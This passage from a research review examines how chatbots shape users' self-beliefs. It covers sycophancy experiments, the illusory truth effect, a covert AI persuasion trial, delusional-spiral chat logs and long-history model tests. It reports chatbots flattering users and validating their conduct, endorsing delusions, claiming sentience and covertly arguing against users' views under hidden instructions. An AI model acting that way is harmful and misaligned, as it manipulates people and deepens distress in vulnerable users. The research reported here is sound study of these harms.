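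By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group had nearly disappeared, with none larger than about 0.08 points. This was partly because the comparison group had slowly moved in a similar direction without a chat. The value profiles of the people who had chatted were still about 60% as far from where they began as they had been right after the conversation. Giving advice on one dilemma after another may itself make people think more about personal interests, and the conversation may have made this happen sooner.

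Participants picked up some of their chatbot's language. Their advice shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But people who borrowed more of the model's words didn't show a larger shift in values, so the borrowing doesn't explain the shift, even though people can come to believe what they hear themselves say. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict their shift either.

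People who chatted also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the summary, and they may have changed their priorities just by thinking about it for longer. Rahman and colleagues point out that all three models may reflect the individualism of the wealthy Western countries whose writing and preferences shaped them. That would explain why all three shifted people the same way, but the experiment didn't test it.

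The practical consequences are uncertain because the researchers did not score which choice people recommended. A brief shift could still matter if it happens while someone is deciding whether to take the job. The result is mildly reassuring about lasting changes in self-concept, because even the conversation's most direct effect was hard to detect one task later. Chatbots meant to change people's minds may have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats designed to shift moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none.

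Unlike the people who discussed personal topics with GPT-4o, these participants did not become more alike in which values they ranked highest. Their values all shifted in roughly the same direction, so they remained about as different from one another as before.

### What flattery does to people's view of themselves

The best-supported finding is that a chatbot's stance toward a user changes what the user thinks of their own behavior. Cheng and colleagues distinguish ordinary sycophancy, such as agreeing that Nice is the capital of France, from "social sycophancy," which affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can be socially sycophantic while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it tells them they didn't. "You're not broken" may work the same way for a user who has said they feel broken.

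In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most Reddit users thought the narrator was in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with Reddit, and imagined themselves as the narrator. On a 7-point scale of how right they thought they were, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points higher than those who read the other reply. Among the 800 people who instead discussed a real conflict of their own, the difference was about 1 point.

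The flattering chatbot also reduced people's willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.45 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 in the real ones. One reason may be that its replies less often mentioned the other person or their perspective. The Decoder reports that the published version of the research covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

The smaller effects in real conflicts suggest that people are harder to sway about events they lived through, but the two experiments differed in other ways, including the length of the exchange. Neither had a group that received no opinion, so some of the difference between the two chatbots' effects may have come from the less flattering one making people feel more at fault. Someone can also believe they were right in an argument with their sister without thinking better of themselves in general.

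*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring self-concept. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and increased their certainty in them, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

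A further experiment found that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain mainly by presenting only the facts on their side, and made the conversation enjoyable mainly by validating them. If the same holds for remarks about the self, "you're not broken" might please users without convincing them, while a list of reasons why their troubles are normal might do more to change their minds. But the researchers separated these causes for people's opinions, not for their ratings of their own intelligence or empathy.

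This fits the mathematical argument by Batista and Griffiths, who add that the damage from one-sided evidence depends on the user's starting belief. Someone whose belief is well founded just ends up with a narrower view, but someone exploring a mistaken idea can become sure of it.

Not all studies find that flattery makes people more certain. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic chatbots on everyday tasks. After three or four exchanges, people's confidence had risen by an average of 0.38 points on a 5-point scale, with no reliable difference between the four chatbots (p = 0.298). However, people who talked to the objective chatbot were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. People also felt less respected by the objective chatbot, rating it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with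 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They rated the ordinary chatbot much like the sycophantic ones, so it may already have been agreeable enough that extra flattery made little difference.

Another experiment, described in a summary that Human Progress reproduces, tested an AI adviser with 1,500 participants on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The adviser flattered people and favored considerations that supported their first inclination, yet on average its advice moved them away from that inclination. This result contradicted the predictions of most of the experts the researchers surveyed. Even a biased adviser may mention a few opposing points that the person hadn't considered. People asking about themselves may get fewer such points, since a chatbot with no other information about them can draw only on their own account.

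### How close these studies come to an unrequested remark

Each of these experiments tests a related question, but none randomly varied whether a chatbot made an unrequested remark about someone's mental state and then measured how that person saw themselves.

| Study | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Personal or impersonal topics | Self-rated traits, immediately afterwards | Whether self-ratings can move during a short chat |
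| Yun and colleagues | Nothing (everyone saw a portrait) | Which portrait people preferred | Whether people find a chatbot's description of them credible |
| Rahman and colleagues | A live chat or a fixed text | Value priorities, immediately and one task later | How quickly a shift fades |
| Cheng and colleagues | A flattering or less flattering chatbot | How far people thought they were in the right | Whether people apply a chatbot's judgment to their own behavior |
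| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots | Certainty and self-rated traits | Whether a chatbot's stance changes how people rate themselves |

The flattery experiments come closest, because the researchers controlled how the chatbot treated the user. But they changed its manner throughout a conversation, and a user might dismiss a single sentence in an otherwise useful answer. Most participants had also come to discuss an opinion or a conflict, so they expected the chatbot to take a position on it.

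Li and colleagues cite other research in which AI gave people feedback about themselves more directly. Chatbots improved people's self-concept by leading them through short gratitude and self-affirmation exercises, while AI tools that criticized people's faces made it worse, as did negative feedback from AI at work. These results suggest that feedback from a machine can change self-concept in either direction, much as feedback from a sensor can change how stressed people say they are. But someone who submits a photograph for assessment expects a judgment, while someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet doesn't expect a remark about their state of mind. They may give such a remark less weight because it has nothing to do with their question, or more because they wonder what prompted it.

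## What repetition and long conversations add

Most of the experiments on chatbots and self-concept lasted one conversation, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may hear many times that they seem burnt out. In principle, the repeated remarks should change the person's belief little, and not at all if the chatbot is only repeating its first judgment. In the earlier example, the user's beliefs about the chatbot justified raising their estimate of being burnt out from 10% to 47% after one remark. If they treat a second remark as fresh evidence, the odds multiply by eight again and the estimate rises to 88%. A third remark raises it to 98%.

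People can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic, because statements they have met before tend to seem truer.

### The illusory truth effect

People tend to find a statement more believable when it is repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In an experiment that Lynn Hasher and her colleagues reported in 1977, people judged plausible statements, such as the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial, in three sessions. They rated the statements that appeared in every session as truer each time, whether or not the statements were true.

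The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, since much of what people hear repeatedly is true. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so they seem to belong together.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that appeared to have gone unpublished, they estimated the illusory truth effect at a little over a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.37).

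The effect of repetition fades with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had 567 people read trivia statements once and then rate some of them for truth alongside new ones, on a seven-point scale. The repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than the new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month.

Each further repetition also adds less. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how true they seemed. Statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, but the largest gain came from seeing a statement a second time. They also describe a study in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about small loans up to seven times. Some readers took this as an attempt to persuade them and believed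 the claim less.

Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it largely prevents repetition from making it seem truer. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.10 when people had judged the statements' truth at the start, compared with 0.47 when they had just read or heard them. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. A user who stops to ask "am I burnt out?" when a chatbot suggests it may therefore be less swayed by hearing it again, for a while, than one who skims past the remark.

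It is uncertain how far any of this applies to remarks about oneself. The studies in the analysis used trivia, headlines, advertisements and political claims, among other things. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) adds moral judgments and health information, but not statements about the reader's own mind. People know more about their own tiredness than about trivia, but Hassan and Barber cite research in which repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

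"You're not broken" is probably less risky to repeat than "you seem burnt out." If repetition makes the whole sentence seem truer, the user should feel more certain that they aren't broken. Ye and colleagues also found that when people first encountered a statement with a sign that it was false, they later rated it as less true than new statements (g = −0.18). But this result combines different kinds of signs, and labelling a statement as false had no clear effect alone.

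### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing whether a chatbot slowly influences people in everyday use. They built a chatbot with web search, a voice mode and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

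For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

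| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The researchers worked out the hypothetical vote after seeing the results. The covert figure of 1 point could easily be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 1.6-point shift in the opposite direction to a 3.7-point shift in the same direction.

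Covert argument did so little partly because it seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to every group's chatbot. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. But the argument also had little effect on the people it did reach, whose views shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

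The covert argument was also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Whether a political view is like a belief about oneself

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because many Americans have no firm opinion about it. Someone who has never considered whether they are burnt out is in a similar position. The covert argument also roughly resembled an unrequested remark, since it was a few sentences about something the user hadn't raised, within an answer on another topic. The trial is therefore some evidence against the idea that brief remarks gradually add up to a large change of belief.

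But a chatbot has far more opportunities to comment on its user than on economic policy. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, whereas the sender of almost any message might be tired or worried. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, soothes most people who write about their troubles.

The trial also pushed people away from their existing views. A remark about the user may instead match a private fear, and it doesn't look like an attempt to win an argument, so the user has less reason to resist it. On the other hand, a user who feels well can check "you seem burnt out" against that feeling, while the voters couldn't check claims about basic income this way. The first difference could make users easier to sway than the voters and the second could make them harder to sway, but the trial can't show which matters more.

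### How strong open persuasion is, and how long it lasts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI models and professional fundraisers also tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a fundraiser by about 7p.

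The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write at human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. "You seem burnt out" contains no supporting facts, so this research gives little reason to expect that remark alone to persuade much. A chatbot that goes on to list nine symptoms, several of which fit, is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

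Even this persuasion mostly wore off, with AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers questioned people again 5 to 10 months later. This complicates the comparison between covert and open argument, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended. If that effect later shrank in the same proportion, the 0.36 standard deviations would become about 0.05, not much more than the covert argument achieved. A company or a habit of speech that reaches people every week can also renew a small effect before it fades, though the covert trial's weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew.

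### The feedback loop

In all these trials the researchers decided what the chatbot would argue, but in ordinary use much of what it says depends on the user. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that this can create a loop. A user might say they suspect their colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot, which tends to agree with people, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user becomes more convinced and writes the next message with less doubt. Because the chatbot responds to the whole conversation so far, it now agrees more firmly. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.

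A simple model with invented numbers shows how this differs from a suggestion planted from outside. Let w be the strength of a user's worry and r the strength with which the chatbot's reply endorses it:

r = k × w

next w = a × w + b × r = (a + bk) × w

Here a is the share of the worry that would last until the next message even without a reply, b is how much a reply adds to the worry, and k is how closely the chatbot mirrors the user. In this example, a is 0.8, b is 0.3, and the worry starts at 10.

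| How closely the chatbot mirrors the user | Worry multiplied each time by | Worry after 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 0) | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 0.95 | 6.0 |
| Fully (k = 1) | 1.10 | 25.9 |

A single outside suggestion raises the worry once and its effect then fades, as in the first row. In a loop, the worry grows whenever a + bk is greater than 1, however small it was at the start. A real worry can't grow forever, so the model describes only the early stage. A fairly small change in how much a chatbot agrees can therefore determine whether a passing thought fades or grows.

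The loop also makes an idea harder to recognize as a suggestion. A witness who hears about a robber's tattoo can remember that the police chatbot brought it up, but a user in a loop hears their own idea back in better prose and may count it as a second opinion. Batista and Griffiths described this error mathematically, and in a loop it is repeated with each message.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt various manners, some meant to encourage paranoia. And because no person took part, the simulations show how a model responds to paranoid text but not how its replies affect people's beliefs.

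Some evidence also goes against the loop's second half, in which agreement strengthens the user's belief. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots told to strengthen people's political views failed to do so, while chatbots told to weaken them reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days. If agreement often fails to strengthen a belief, many loops will never start. However, Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people more certain.

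### What chat logs show about delusions

The most direct evidence of such loops comes from people who developed delusions while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of whom belonged to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest.

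Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appear to be almost exactly the same logs to ask who was influencing whom. Their model treats each delusional message as a push toward further delusional messages, which weakens over time:

log-odds that a message is delusional = speaker's baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ adds up the user's earlier delusional messages and z₂ adds up the chatbot's, with older messages counting for less. β₁ and β₂ set how much weight each total gets. The researchers fitted the equation separately to the users' messages and the chatbots'.

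| Whose earlier messages | Whose later messages | Turns until the influence halves | Average effect on the odds of delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's | Chatbot's | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot's | User's | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User's | User's | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's | Chatbot's | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, as expected if the loop exists. But the strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had begun to endorse a delusion, it tended to continue. A user's delusional message had a large immediate effect on the chatbot's reply, but that effect soon faded.

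The same thing could happen with an ordinary remark. Once a chatbot has written "you seem burnt out," those words are part of the input for each later reply, so it may return to the idea even if the user ignored it. The user would then encounter the idea a second time, and the second encounter makes the most difference to how true a statement seems.

The model shows only that some messages tend to come before others. A user who hasn't slept for three nights may write stranger and stranger messages whatever the chatbot does, and if the chatbot goes along with them, its agreement will seem to predict the messages that follow. For about a third of the user messages that the AI labelled as delusional, most of the human raters disagreed. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no delusions, so the 15.5% describes only these 19 people, not chatbot users in general.

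### Reports from people who were harmed

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, which also supplied some of the chat logs. Just over half came from the affected people, and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Over half of all the accounts mentioned isolation, 17% mentioned losing a job, and four described a death by suicide. About a third of the people had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 6% had a psychotic disorder.

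These accounts show that serious harm can accompany heavy chatbot use, and they give researchers an idea of what to look for. They can't show how common such harm is, because everyone who wrote in believed a chatbot had done damage. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A typical estimate is that about 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year. At that rate, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would include about 225,000 new cases a year even if it had no effect on anyone, and many of those people would talk to it about their delusions. OpenAI's weekly estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania also can't show whether ChatGPT caused those signs.

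The figure of 50 in 102 could also be too low or too high. The chatbot may have agreed with people who didn't mention it, and a relative may have assumed it agreed without seeing the conversation. Moore and colleagues mention another search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have contributed to harm. Case notes depend less on who volunteers, but they still record only what a patient happened to tell a doctor.

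### How a long history changes a model's replies

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but they can give different models the same conversation and compare the replies. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) did this with a conversation in which a researcher played "Lee," a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Five models responded to 12 worrying messages from Lee with no earlier conversation, after 50 turns, and after all 116. The models received the chatbot's side of the conversation as if they had written it. People scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it.

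GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became less risky, offering more help and more reality checks as the history grew. They often drew on the relationship in the conversation, admitting earlier mistakes so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed when they began responding differently.

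A long conversation therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot worse. GPT-5.2 Instant had the lowest average risk score of the five models, 0.12. It is also the model that told the San Francisco user they weren't broken. A readiness to notice distress may have helped it with Lee and made it tiresome to people asking about dating, though the experiment didn't test that.

Lee was fictional, and the researchers collected only one reply to nearly every message. They also tested the models without the instructions that companies add to their apps, and newer models have replaced all five. The results are good evidence that models can differ greatly in how they handle the same history, but weaker evidence about any particular chatbot now in use.

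### When a remark outlives its conversation

Until recently, starting a new chat usually broke any loop, because the model no longer had access to what it had said. Many chatbots now keep information from one chat to the next. For example, a chatbot might tell a user in March that they seem burnt out, when they have only had a bad week. Its memory system then saves the note "user is dealing with burnout." When the user asks in April where to go on holiday, the chatbot might suggest somewhere quiet "given your burnout."

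The April reply presents the chatbot's guess about burnout as a fact, much as asking about "the" broken headlight implied there was one, and the user may not remember that the idea came from the chatbot. It also comes a month after the first remark, whose effect on how true the idea seems would have nearly worn off by then. Because the reply appears in an unrelated conversation, it can look like an independent observation.

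Morrin and colleagues note that the harms in their accounts began mostly between April and September 2025, and that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in April. But OpenAI also released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o around that time, and the number of users was growing quickly, so we can't separate these explanations by timing alone.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often a mistaken remark carries over, or how it affects the user. Nicholls and colleagues discuss memory across chats but put Lee's whole history into a single conversation. Velez and colleagues let people bring a profile from their previous chatbot but didn't compare them with people who had none. Akbulut and colleagues varied whether a chatbot had information about its user, but studied how people saw the chatbot, not whether its errors spread.

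Memory could also help. If the user replies in March that it was only a bad week, the system might save that instead. A chatbot with access to six months of cheerful messages also has better grounds for judging a gloomy one than a chatbot with access to the gloomy message alone. Whether memory helps depends on whether the system saves what the user said or what the chatbot inferred, and on whether the user finds out which one was saved.
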